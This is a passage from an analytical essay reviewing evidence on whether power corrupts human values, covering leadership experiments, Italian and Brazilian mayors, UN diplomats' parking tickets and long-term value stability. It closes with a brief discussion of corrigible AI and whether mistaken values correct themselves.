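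The experimenters made some effort to isolate that effect by having every selfish option give the leader 5 points for each 6 that the followers lost. In the model, discomfort is proportional to the amount taken, so a leader who found 50 points not worth the discomfort would also refuse 150, unless power had reduced the discomfort. But breaking a rule may also cause a fixed amount of discomfort, however much the person takes. If that discomfort is equivalent to losing 80 points, the person will refuse 50 points and accept 150 without any change in their values.

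Adding followers also spread the loss across more people. When a leader with three followers took the extra 50 points, the followers still lost 60 in total, but only 20 each. Someone who minds hurting any one person badly might find this easier, even if power had not affected them.

In the second experiment, the estimated chance that a high-power leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 per cent when the followers arrived, and then to 39 per cent when the very selfish option appeared. The larger increase came with the larger temptation, so the experiments are good evidence that people with more power do more harm, but not that their values have become worse.

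In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later varied how many options and followers leaders had, in a similar way. Having more options directly increased selfish behaviour, while having more followers increased it only indirectly, by making leaders reason less from moral principles. In the abstract, they call this evidence for the indirect effect "suggestive". If that finding holds up, it would be a small example of real corruption, because leaders' moral reasoning would have worsened along with their conduct.

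### Whether good character protects people

Bendahan and colleagues measured leaders' honesty with a personality questionnaire weeks before their second experiment. Honest leaders behaved less selfishly at the start, but their selfishness grew with power about as much as other leaders' did. This fits poorly with the idea that power reveals character, which implies that people who were decent beforehand should use it well. Testosterone made more difference than honesty, with selfish behaviour rising more than twice as steeply with power in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. Mead (2018) proposed that power leads to abuse through narcissistic entitlement, a sense of deserving more than others, and that power should increase this entitlement most in people with high testosterone.

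Katherine DeCelles and her co-authors reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured moral identity, which is how important being caring, fair and generous is to someone's sense of self. In their experiment, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, 102 students wrote about either a time when they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more improved their chance of winning $100, but if the group took too much, nobody could win.

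Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among students who wrote about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. In a related survey of 173 working adults, assertive people were more likely than passive people to admit cheating their employer if they had a weak moral identity, and less likely if they had a strong one.

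Other studies fit the same pattern. MacLellan describes a 2001 experiment by Serena Chen and colleagues in which people divided work between themselves and an absent person. When given power, people who saw relationships as exchanges left more of the work to the other person, while those who felt responsible for others took on more themselves. According to Nautilus' *Why power brings out your true self*, feeling powerful made European Americans more selfish and Asian Americans less selfish.

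The DeCelles and Bendahan results may differ because DeCelles measured how much people cared about being good, while Bendahan measured honesty. A more worrying explanation is that DeCelles's students only remembered having power, while Bendahan's leaders actually had it and stood to gain more by abusing it. Good character might do less to prevent selfish behaviour when the temptation is real. The DeCelles experiment was also small for comparing two kinds of people under two conditions, since the differences were about one point in ten.

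### What the pooled studies show

Tyler Sabey and colleagues tested the approach and inhibition theory in *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis that pools earlier studies covering 813 samples and 269,534 people. The results largely supported the theory. Power was associated with attention to rewards, positive feelings and uninhibited behaviour, and it influenced behaviour more through emotions than through thoughts. But uninhibited behaviour is not necessarily selfish. Sabey told the W. P. Carey School of Business (*Why power makes people bolder*, 2026) that power is "like caffeine" and increases helping as well as aggression.

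Another meta-analysis, *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025), pooled 245 samples and separated how powerful people felt from how much power they had. Feeling powerful made people bolder. Actual power made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but it also directly made them more restrained. One possible reason is that holding a real position brings duties that remembering one does not.

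*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) is the most relevant meta-analysis for selfishness. It combined 106 effects from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, in which researchers temporarily made people feel powerful and then measured helping, giving or cooperation. On average, power made no significant difference. In experiments that gave people a powerful role, the effect was −0.10 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.35 to 0.15). The interval allows for a modest harmful effect but not a large one. In experiments where people recalled having power, the effect was −0.03 standard deviations.

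By comparison, the rise from 39 to 78 per cent in Bendahan's first experiment corresponds to about one standard deviation. Temptation probably explains much of the gap, because Bendahan's powerful leaders had more to take, whereas everyone faces the same choice after a memory task. The simplest reading of both results is that the opportunities that come with power make people much more selfish, while a brief feeling of power has little effect.

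Zhu and colleagues also found that power increased generosity by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see the behaviour and reduced it by 0.37 when nobody could, though the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance. This difference would be a reason to worry about rulers who can act in secret, but the evidence for it is fragile. The ten effects for visible behaviour come from only four works. Two of these, a thesis and a journal article, have experiments with identical group sizes and shares of women, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted the same experiments twice. The results of those experiments are among the largest of the ten. The list of studies also contains apparent errors, such as negative effects with entirely positive confidence intervals.

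### Problems with the methods

Many of these studies ask people to recall a time when they had power. This method is cheap and works online, but it doesn't always make people feel powerful. Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell, in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, ran three preregistered studies, which means they published their plans before collecting data. In two, the standard tasks did not change how powerful people felt. A modified task worked in the third, but feeling powerful did not make people care less about their reputation.

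Defenders of the method explain such failures by citing a finding by Lammers and co-authors that the effect depends on how easily people can remember having power, which differs between groups. Another difficulty is that workers on a popular online platform widely dislike the task, according to Rinderknecht's *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (2019). Even successfully making people feel powerful may not affect their behaviour. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reported that a 2015 replication of research on "power posing" found that people who adopted expansive postures felt more powerful but took no more risks.

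*Why being in charge could be making you worse at your job* (World Economic Forum, 2018) describes an experiment in real workplaces, based on what its researchers told the London School of Economics. They followed 108 managers for ten working days and made them feel powerful on half of those days. The managers reported more abusive behaviour on the days when they felt powerful. Comparing the same manager on different days is a strength, since it removes differences in character between managers. But the managers reported their own behaviour, and feeling powerful might have made them readier to admit to abuse.

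When powerful participants behave worse than powerless ones, power may have made the first group worse or powerlessness may have made the second group better. Separating these explanations requires a neutral comparison group, which most studies lack. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) examined 399 studies and found that 64 per cent compared only high power with low power, while 17 per cent also included a neutral group. Of the studies without a neutral group whose discussion could be coded, more than half still attributed the result to high power. In their own experiments, Schaerer and colleagues found that powerful and powerless people were equally inclined to treat others as objects. A study comparing only those two groups would have reported no effect of power.

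Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data in dozens of papers, co-wrote several on power. One of these, "Power increases hypocrisy" (2010), reported that powerful people condemn others' cheating more strongly than they restrain their own. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a reading list by the writer Gwern, advises readers to check or discard all of Stapel's work. Joris Lammers, the 2010 paper's lead author, says the investigating committee cleared it. Without an independent replication, it is still safer to give the paper no weight.

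Another of Stapel's papers has at least been tested independently. The original study, with 113 participants, distinguished power over others from personal power, which is freedom from other people's influence. Mayiwar and Lai (2019) repeated it with 295 people in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*. They failed to reproduce its effects on bold behaviour and only partly reproduced those on stereotyping. The original authors replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the results largely supported their findings, partly because the two kinds of power again produced similar levels of boldness. This isn't very persuasive, since the levels would also be similar if neither kind had any effect.

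*Power corrupts, but control doesn't* separates power over other people from control over one's own life and attributes the antisocial effects of high positions to power over others. If that is right, technology that makes people more independent would be less dangerous than technology that lets them command others.

The best-known study of power is also one of the least informative. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. The guards made prisoners do push-ups and sleep on concrete, and Zimbardo stopped the study after six days. The participants may not have been typical people, as Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* discusses. Random assignment made the guards similar to the prisoners, but not to people who would never volunteer for a prison study.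 The study also had no group of guards working under different rules, so it cannot separate the effect of power from the effect of the prison Zimbardo built.

### From an hour's power to lasting power

The leaders in Bendahan's experiments came closer to unaccountable power than most people ever do. Their followers could not refuse, retaliate or find out who had underpaid them. But leaders in the first experiment earned only between about $12 and $21, and no leader had power over more than three people. The country doctor who comes to control a powerful AI would be so far outside this range that we can't usefully estimate her behaviour from these results.

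Laboratory experiments could overstate or understate how selfishly people use power. Taking a few dollars from a fellow student may feel like a move in a game, especially when the instructions list it as an option, so people might be more careful with power that could ruin someone's life. Business students may also be more selfish than average. MacLellan cites an experiment in which they contributed less to a common fund than nurses did. On the other hand, participants have not spent years among flatterers or become afraid of what would happen if they lost power.

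The hardest part of real power to reproduce in a laboratory is its duration. In Bendahan's second experiment, high-power leaders became more selfish over 15 rounds while low-power leaders did not, but the high-power leaders also received more power twice during those rounds. Nobody had great power from start to finish, so the experiment can't show whether holding power, rather than gaining more of it, makes people more selfish. Finding that out would require following people through years in office.

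## Field evidence on office, immunity and sudden wealth

Officials who behave worse when nobody can punish them may only have lost a reason to behave well, so their conduct alone does not show that power has corrupted their values.

If power changes a person's values, the change should grow with time in power even when the checks on that person stay the same. It should also outlast the power, so that a person who becomes accountable again still wants what they wanted in office, whether or not they can get it. Most field studies can test only the first prediction.

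### Italian mayors and their contractors

Italian towns choose contractors for public works by auction. An engineer sets a maximum price, and firms bid by offering a discount on it. Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017), in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, examined auctions held between 2000 and 2005 to see whether the results changed as mayors stayed longer in office.

Long-serving mayors differ from new ones partly because voters chose to keep them. Coviello and Gagliarducci therefore estimated the effect of an extra term at the point where an incumbent barely won or barely lost, since luck largely settles such elections. Across 12,687 auctions, an extra term reduced the number of bidders by about 11 per cent and the winning discount by about 6 per cent. The largest share of contracts won by a single firm rose by about a quarter. The cost to the public was small, roughly 3,400 euros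 on an average project of 540,000.

They then compared mayors first elected shortly before a 1993 law that limited mayors to two terms with those first elected shortly after it. The law did not count terms that had already begun, so the earlier group could serve one more term. This comparison gave somewhat larger effects, with about 17 per cent fewer bidders and a discount about 10 per cent smaller. The two methods rely on different sources of chance variation, so their agreement makes the effect of time in office fairly convincing.

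Experienced mayors' projects also finished about a month later, which is evidence against the idea that they were paying more for better work. Coviello and Gagliarducci favour collusion as the explanation, although they have no direct evidence of misconduct. In their model, some mayors and some firms are willing to collude from the start and the rest never are. Each term, a willing mayor meets a random firm, and they make a deal if the firm is willing too. If one firm in five is willing, the chance that such a mayor has found a partner is 20 per cent in the first term, 36 per cent by the second and 49 per cent by the third.

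In this model, conduct gets steadily worse even though nobody's values change. Studying only mayors whose first term was clean would not show whether values change, because a mayor who is willing to be corrupt but has not yet met a partner also looks clean.

### Brazilian mayors in their last term

Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so second-term mayors cannot seek immediate re-election. In 2003 the federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by lottery. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used the audit reports on 476 municipalities to calculate the share of audited money that was diverted or spent on rigged contracts or inflated prices. The share was 7.4 per cent under second-term mayors and 5.5 per cent under first-term mayors, which they report as 27 per cent lower.

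They then tried to rule out other reasons for the gap.

| First-term mayors in the comparison | Other explanation addressed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1.9 |
| All, adjusted for many known differences | Richer, larger or better-educated towns | 2.7 |
| Those whose town narrowly rejected the incumbent | Unmeasured differences between towns | 3.8 |
| Those likely to win re-election | Second-term mayors are more skilled politicians | 3.4 |
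| Those who had been mayor before | Second-term mayors have had time to learn how to steal | 3.8 |

The estimate from narrow elections is the least certain. It ranged from 2.8 to 4.7 points depending on the statistical model. The lowest figure could easily be due to chance, though a gap remained in every model.

The gap was about 9 points in places without local media, but small in places with local media or a public prosecutor. Reporters and prosecutors may restrain mayors when voters no longer can.

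Ferraz and Finan also counted breaches that voters would rarely notice, such as awarding a contract after too few firms had bid. First-term and second-term mayors committed these about equally often. If mayors had become less scrupulous, or better at breaking rules, second-term mayors should have committed more of these breaches too. The test is imperfect because many of the breaches, such as serving out-of-date school lunches, could be due to incompetence. Ferraz and Finan accept that they cannot fully rule out that mayors learn corruption over time.

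The Brazilian evidence points mainly to missing accountability, but the prospect of re-election reduced measured theft by only about a quarter. The total amount stolen is less certain than the difference between mayors who could run again and those who could not. A later study of the same programme, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, classed 30 per cent of the audited money as diverted. It estimated that audits saved each municipality about 567,000 reais a year, and considered several possible explanations, including that voters used the audits to remove dishonest mayors or that the mayors who remained became more careful.

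The evidence on mayors who had nothing to fear from voters does not support Seth Herd's hope that a ruler with nothing to fear would be kinder. However, those mayors still had to provide for life after office, which Herd's ruler would not have to do.

In Italy, mayors in their last permitted term ran slightly better auctions than other mayors, with about 10 per cent more bidders and fewer contracts going to local firms. Coviello and Gagliarducci suggest that these mayors still had careers to protect. About 46 per cent of them later won another post in the same town's administration, often a seat on the council. The pattern held in large cities, where the chance of promotion is better, and reversed in small ones. Term limits seem to do little harm when officials still want something that others can refuse them, such as another post.

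### Diplomats who could not be fined

Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking fines. In five years they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used the tickets to compare how officials from 149 countries behave when they face no legal penalty.

Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each a year, Egypt's 141, Nigeria's 59 and Italy's 15. Those from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had almost none. Diplomats from countries rated as more corrupt in surveys tended to have more unpaid tickets. Moving from a rating like Nigeria's to one like Norway's was associated with about 80 per cent fewer. There were many exceptions, and the raw correlation was only about 0.18. Diplomats from Colombia and Ecuador, for example, had no unpaid tickets, although both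 countries are rated as fairly corrupt.

If only fear of punishment kept people honest, diplomats from every mission should have parked illegally. The Norwegians evidently brought some restraint from home that didn't depend on the police. It may have been conscience, or worry about what their foreign ministry would think. Fisman and Miguel looked for signs of pressure from home. A search of 504 European news outlets found only 25 stories about the parking violations, few of them about the home country's own diplomats, and early offenders did not leave New York any sooner than others. They concede that this is inconclusive. If pressure from home did matter, the tickets measure what a country tolerates rather than what its diplomats personally value.

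In autumn 2002 the city gained the power to take diplomatic number plates away from persistent offenders, and unpaid tickets fell by more than 98 per cent, a factor of more than fifty. The difference between a Nigerian and a Norwegian background corresponds to a fall of 80 per cent, a factor of five. So a modest penalty had a much larger effect than that difference in background, at least for an offence that is easy to give up.

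Diplomats also got more tickets the longer they stayed. Fisman and Miguel report a rise of 8.4 per cent a month, but their regression uses the logarithm of months, so the estimate means about 6 per cent more tickets for each doubling of time in the city. The rise was steeper for diplomats from countries with little corruption, at about 11 per cent per doubling for a corruption rating like Norway's and 4 per cent for one like Nigeria's. They think living in a city without enforcement partly eroded the standards diplomats had brought with them.

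This is the closest these studies come to showing that values get worse under immunity, but the evidence is weak. The 11 per cent increase was from a rate close to zero, so it was small in absolute terms, and the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant in a model that compared each diplomat only with themselves. New arrivals may also have needed time to learn that fines were not enforced. The crackdown could not show whether they had learned this or their standards had slipped, because the threat of losing a number plate deters people in either case. A better test would follow the same diplomats to their next posting in a city that does not enforce its fines, and compare them with colleagues who had never lived in New York.

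### Sudden wealth

Money makes people less dependent on others, and lotteries distribute it almost at random among players. Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006), in *Personal Income and Attitudes Toward Redistribution*, surveyed Americans who had won lottery prizes of different sizes. Those who had won more were more hostile to taxes on inheritance and slightly more opposed to redistribution, but their broader views on inequality were much the same. Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, followed people in Britain before and after a win. Winners moved towards the political right and became less egalitarian, and larger wins had larger effects.

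These changes are at most value drift. Someone who turns against a tax they now expect to pay may have the same principles as before but different interests. Whether moving to the right is corruption depends on one's politics, and neither study measured whether winners treated anyone worse.

Piff and colleagues (2012) did claim to find that upper-class people treat others worse, in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*. Observers at road junctions in California recorded that drivers of expensive cars cut off other drivers and pedestrians more often. In another of the seven studies, people prompted to feel upper-class took more sweets from a jar supposedly meant for children. The paper became famous, but the psychologist Gregory Francis soon argued that it was not credible for all seven studies to succeed, given their modest size.

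Larger studies have mostly found otherwise. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) used big representative samples from several countries and mostly found that people of higher class were more generous and helpful. *Having less, giving more?* (Stamos and colleagues, 2020) reported two preregistered replications of an earlier experiment by Piff on class and generosity, which failed to reproduce its result.

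The most useful study for separating conduct from values is a Dutch field experiment by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop. They deliberately delivered envelopes, some containing money, to the wrong homes and recorded who sent them on. Rich households returned more than poor ones, but poor households needed the money more and had more pressing problems. After allowing for that, the researchers found no difference in how much rich and poor cared about other people, so the gap in return rates was not evidence that the rich had better values.

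### Diagnosing leaders from a distance

*Hubris syndrome: An acquired personality disorder?* (Owen and Davidson, 2009) makes the most direct claim that power changes the person. David Owen is a former British foreign secretary who trained as a doctor, and Jonathan Davidson is a psychiatrist. They reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers for signs such as contempt for advice, treating the nation's interests as one's own, and a belief that only history or God can judge one's actions. They concluded that David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush had developed the syndrome. They say it appears after a person gains power and usually fades after they lose it.

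If they are right, some leaders' judgement does go wrong in office. But they examined none of these leaders as patients. They worked from biographies and public records, already knowing how each leader had fared, and Owen had been active in politics alongside some of them. A prime minister's decision to overrule the cabinet looks resolute or deluded depending on whether the war is won. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, acknowledge a similar problem with judging dictators. Historians and journalists may notice signs of bad character in leaders who did great harm but overlook the same signs in leaders who did good.

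Even if the description is accurate, the cause is still uncertain. A leader who has won three elections has some reason to be confident. They have also had years to replace critics with admirers, and could make worse decisions because nobody brings them bad news. That could also explain why the syndrome is said to fade after office, since former leaders have to listen to people again. In a fairer test, raters would judge speeches and minutes from early and late in many careers, with names and dates removed. The sample would include leaders whose time in office ended well.

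### Who gets power in the first place

Some leaders may already have bad values when they gain power. Althaus and Baumann argue that people with highly malevolent personalities often rise to power, and their examples include Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Saddam Hussein. They count people as malevolent if they are markedly narcissistic, psychopathic, sadistic or Machiavellian (ready to deceive and manipulate others for their own ends). Such people tend to crave power, and some of these traits may help them get it. The traits also seem fairly stable over life, which suggests that leaders who have them usually had them before taking office.

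Some evidence suggests that individual character matters, and not just the system. Althaus and Baumann point out that Mikhail Gorbachev and Marcus Aurelius came to power in rather autocratic systems and governed comparatively well. But they picked these few examples knowing the results, so the examples cannot show how often this happens. Character is hard to measure because the most dangerous people have the strongest reasons to hide what they are like. Much of the research on psychopaths uses prisoners, so it misses those who were never caught, and a clever candidate for office can lie on a questionnaire.

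Power may also let sincere believers act on harmful values they already had. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) defines fanaticism by complete certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means, including violence. It identifies fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and notes that the leaders involved held such views long before they ruled. Hitler set out his in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he became chancellor, and Lenin was calling for a "war of extermination" in 1906.

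The count of atrocities is weaker evidence than it seems, because the definition of fanaticism includes willingness to use violence, which guarantees some link with mass killing. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected that liberal states had supported atrocities, such as the killing of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66. One of the essay's authors replied that fanatical anti-communism was largely to blame. That may be true, but if supporting a massacre is enough to make a government's motives fanatical, almost no counterexample could count against the theory. The evidence that these leaders held their views before they gained power is stronger, and does not depend on the count.

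Fanatics would also be hard to correct. The essay argues that their certainty makes them resist reflection, and that even an idealised version of a fanatic might endorse the same values. In a reply on LessWrong, a co-author contrasted them with "pure conquerors", who want power for its own sake and would in principle be open to reflection and compromise. The distinction is plausible, but there is little evidence about how willing conquerors are to reconsider once they have won.

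Choosing rulers by lot would avoid favouring people who seek power, but it could still select someone with extreme views on punishment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent agreed that if hell did not exist we should create it to punish evil people, chose "forever" as the length of the punishment, and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey the figure was 19 to 25 per cent. Agreeing with a survey question is easy, and many of these people would surely hesitate to create such a place, but a ruler with a sufficiently powerful AI might only have to ask for it.

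## How values change over a lifetime, and what a much longer life might do

Fanatics such as Hitler, who held much the same views in 1945 as in 1925, may be a poor guide to how much people usually change. To find that out, researchers question the same people repeatedly over many years. They often report a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank on, say, kindness, and 0 if people's early ranks don't help predict their later ones. The correlation would stay at 1 if everyone became kinder by the same amount, so researchers usually report average changes as well.

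### From school to old age

The longest studies measured personality, which is related to values but not the same as them. In about 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 pupils aged around 14 on six traits such as perseverance and conscientiousness. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, traced the survivors, and 174 of them rated themselves on the same traits and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. None of the positive correlations between ratings made 63 years apart was statistically significant, and the largest was 0.12.

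The change of raters may explain much of this. At 77, people's self-ratings correlated only 0.26 to 0.48 with ratings by their friends and relatives, so even an unchanged trait would have looked unstable. When Harris and colleagues allowed for differences between raters, they estimated a stability of 0.26 for steadiness of mood and 0.22 for conscientiousness, though the second figure narrowly missed statistical significance.

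Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019), in *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, avoided the problem by comparing how 1,795 Americans described themselves as high-school students in 1960 and again 50 years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. At 0.31, a teenager's score accounts for only about a tenth of the differences between people in their sixties. People also changed on average by a little more than half a standard deviation per trait, mostly in ways they would probably welcome. They became calmer, more responsible and more sensitive to other people.

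Long studies of values are rarer. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two earlier ones that cover a large part of adult life. Both use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts human values into ten basic types, such as benevolence, power and security.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and measured nine of the ten value types. The average correlation was 0.53 between one survey and the next, one to three years later, and 0.44 over the whole 12 years. Most of the apparent change had therefore appeared by the next survey, which suggests that it came from imprecise answers and passing moods. Millennials, the youngest group, had the least stable values, with a 12-year correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.47 for baby boomers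 and 0.40 for the generation before them.

The other study, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), used two German panels, one that followed peace activists for 18 years and one that followed the general population for 26. People's values kept changing until about age 40. They came to care more about others and about security and tradition, and less about power and success. Some of this apparent moral growth may show only that people had started families in their thirties, because the general-population panel measured "conservation" values, such as security and tradition, by asking about a happy partnership and having children.

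*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that values are much more stable in people who consider them highly important. The average rate of change across all values could therefore overstate how quickly people abandon the ones they care about most.

### Lasting changes and passing moods

People who answer a question differently two years later may have changed their minds, or they may have been undecided both times. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tried to separate these cases with 183 items on attitudes and behaviour from an American survey that questioned people three times over four years. They predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

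third answer = *a* + *b*[*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer].

If people's answers vary around a settled view, the first two answers predict a later one equally well, and *φ* is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer predicts it better, and *φ* rises towards 1. Most estimates were between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40 per cent of the items showed no evidence of lasting change.

One question in the three surveys was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all of them had been wavering, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third survey. In fact 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

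Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalysed the same items with another method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. A model of settled views fitted the data better in 71 per cent of cases, and a model of lasting change in 16 per cent. But the data covered only four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) found strong evidence that people change lastingly over their lives, although these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 609 items from five countries, likewise concludes that personal change is common but generally small.

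Such small changes could still add up over a much longer life. Suppose 1 per cent of people permanently changed their minds on some question every two years, and everyone was equally likely to do so. About 78 per cent would still hold their original view after 50 years, but only about 8 per cent would after 500.

### Societies that change as people die

If few adults change their minds, a society's values change mainly because younger generations replace older ones. In 1972, more than 40 per cent of American adults surveyed supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey think much cultural change happens through generational replacement, because adults' answers to most survey questions on gender, family, race and civil liberties showed no sign of lasting change.

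Opinion on gay marriage is one exception. Many Americans changed their minds about it between 2006 and 2014, when political leaders were changing their positions too. Opinion on legalising marijuana also moved a long way, but mostly because younger generations replaced older ones. The method may understate how much people change together, because it cannot detect a shift that moves everyone by the same amount.

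Much longer lives would slow this kind of change. If people become adults at 20 and die at 80, the adult population turns over completely in 60 years, but if they die at 1,000, that takes 980 years. If every American voter of 1972 were still alive, the country might have taken far longer to accept interracial marriage. A long-lived society could therefore suffer from too little change in values, even if each member's values eventually changed a great deal.

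### How much change people expect

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson reported that people underestimate how much they will change. They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personality, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years or would change over the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted.

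People may exaggerate how much they changed in the past, so the gap could come partly from faulty memory. Predicting little change can also be sensible. If someone expects their values to change but cannot tell in which direction, their best single guess is their present values, just as the best single guess for a fair game of chance is breaking even.

In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change in people generally between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents rated personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else. But data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that average personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. If people make the same mistake about themselves, they may be too willing to trust their future selves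 with power that nobody can take back.

### Extending the curve

To estimate what would happen over centuries, we need a formula for how the correlation falls with time. A simple one is

correlation after *t* years = *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*^*t*,

where *s* is the share of the differences between people that never changes and *r* is how much of the rest persists each year. If *r* is 0.97 and *s* is 0, the correlation is about 0.22 after 50 years and practically zero after 500. If *s* is 0.5, it is still 0.61 after 50 years and never falls below 0.5.

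Existing data hardly constrain *s*. Damian and colleagues' figure of 0.23 is close to an earlier estimate they cite, in which personality correlations starting in adolescence level off at about 0.20 before correction for error. By contrast, a meta-analytic model in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016) put the stable share at about 70 per cent of what personality tests reliably measure, according to Replication Index's *Open SOEP* (2019). These figures differ partly because of the correction for error and partly because of the ages studied.

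The Dutch figures on values show how little we can learn from one lifetime about how values would change over a much longer one. Correlations averaged 0.54 for surveys one year apart and 0.44 for surveys 12 years apart. If imprecise answers reduce every measured correlation to about 55 per cent of its true value, at least three different patterns of change fit these figures about equally well. The table gives the true correlation that each pattern implies.

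| History | 12 years | 50 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything drifts (*s* = 0, *r* = 0.982) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Half never changes (*s* = 0.5, *r* = 0.958) | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| As above, but the "permanent" half fades by 0.1 per cent a year | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

A large 50-year study could probably distinguish the first history from the other two. But the measured correlations in the second and third would by then differ by only about 0.01, less than the chance error in a study as large as Damian's. Nobody can therefore learn from ordinary lives whether the stable part of a person is permanent or fades very slowly, even though the two would lead to vastly different outcomes over a thousand years.

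The formula also wrongly assumes that people change at the same rate all their lives. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) pooled 152 studies and found that the correlation of personality traits over about seven years rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. A study that starts at 16 includes the years of fastest change, so it exaggerates how quickly a fifty-year-old would drift. None of these figures allow for drugs, injury or enhancement, which could change a person much faster.

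This formula keeps the spread of values across the population the same, so at a correlation of zero a person's values are like those of someone picked at random. That would not mean the person had become bad. But if people had trusted the country doctor with great power because of her character, her values would eventually be no more like her original ones than a random person's.

The spread stays the same because the formula includes a pull towards the average. When *r* is 0.97 and *s* is 0, people keep 97 per cent of their distance from the average each year, and chance moves them by about 0.24 standard deviations. Without the pull, these yearly changes would accumulate, and after 500 years a typical person would be more than five standard deviations from where they started, further out than almost anyone alive today. If the pull comes from living among people with ordinary values, a group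 of uploaded minds that talked mainly to one another might lose it.

### Whether mistakes correct themselves

A pull towards the average would not necessarily lead people to better values. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Dai asked whether anything else would. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process reaches the same end, like the slopes from which water runs into the same lake. If human values have a broad basin, people who start with somewhat mistaken values will still reach the right ones by reflection, but if the basin is narrow, small mistakes can lead them to different values.

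Dai was responding to Paul Christiano's argument about corrigible AI, which helps the people in charge correct it. Such an AI may start with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants, but it knows the overseer would like the mistake fixed, so in Christiano's view it should improve itself and build successors that improve further. Dai pointed out that the overseer may be wrong too, in which case the AI would only copy the overseer's mistakes.

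Some of his examples are mistakes about what matters, such as giving too much weight to a current religion or ideology. Others are mistakes in how people change their minds, which may be more dangerous because they make other mistakes harder to correct. People may avoid arguments against their moral beliefs or admire those who are most certain, and many powerful people prefer advisers who agree with them.

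In a simple model, a person picks up one new moral mistake each decade, while reflection corrects a tenth of the existing ones. Existing mistakes also lead to new ones, because someone who is too sure of a creed avoids the people who would challenge it. If every hundred existing mistakes produce five more each decade, the total levels off at 20. If they produce 12, the total grows without limit, because mistakes produce new ones faster than reflection removes them. Someone who started with no mistakes would have about 5 after 60 years in the first case and about 6 in the second. After 1,000 years, the totals would be about 20 and 312. The numbers are invented, but they show that two people could seem equally wise throughout an ordinary life and still end up with very different numbers of mistakes if they lived much longer.

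A reader of Dai's post guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. He thought a careful process could remove mistakes faster than it introduced them, partly because it is harder to be wrong about general principles of learning than about particular values. This argument is less convincing for values than for facts, since mistakes about values seldom lead to an obvious failure. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, and gave three as a generous estimate of the number of people working on the relevant philosophical questions.

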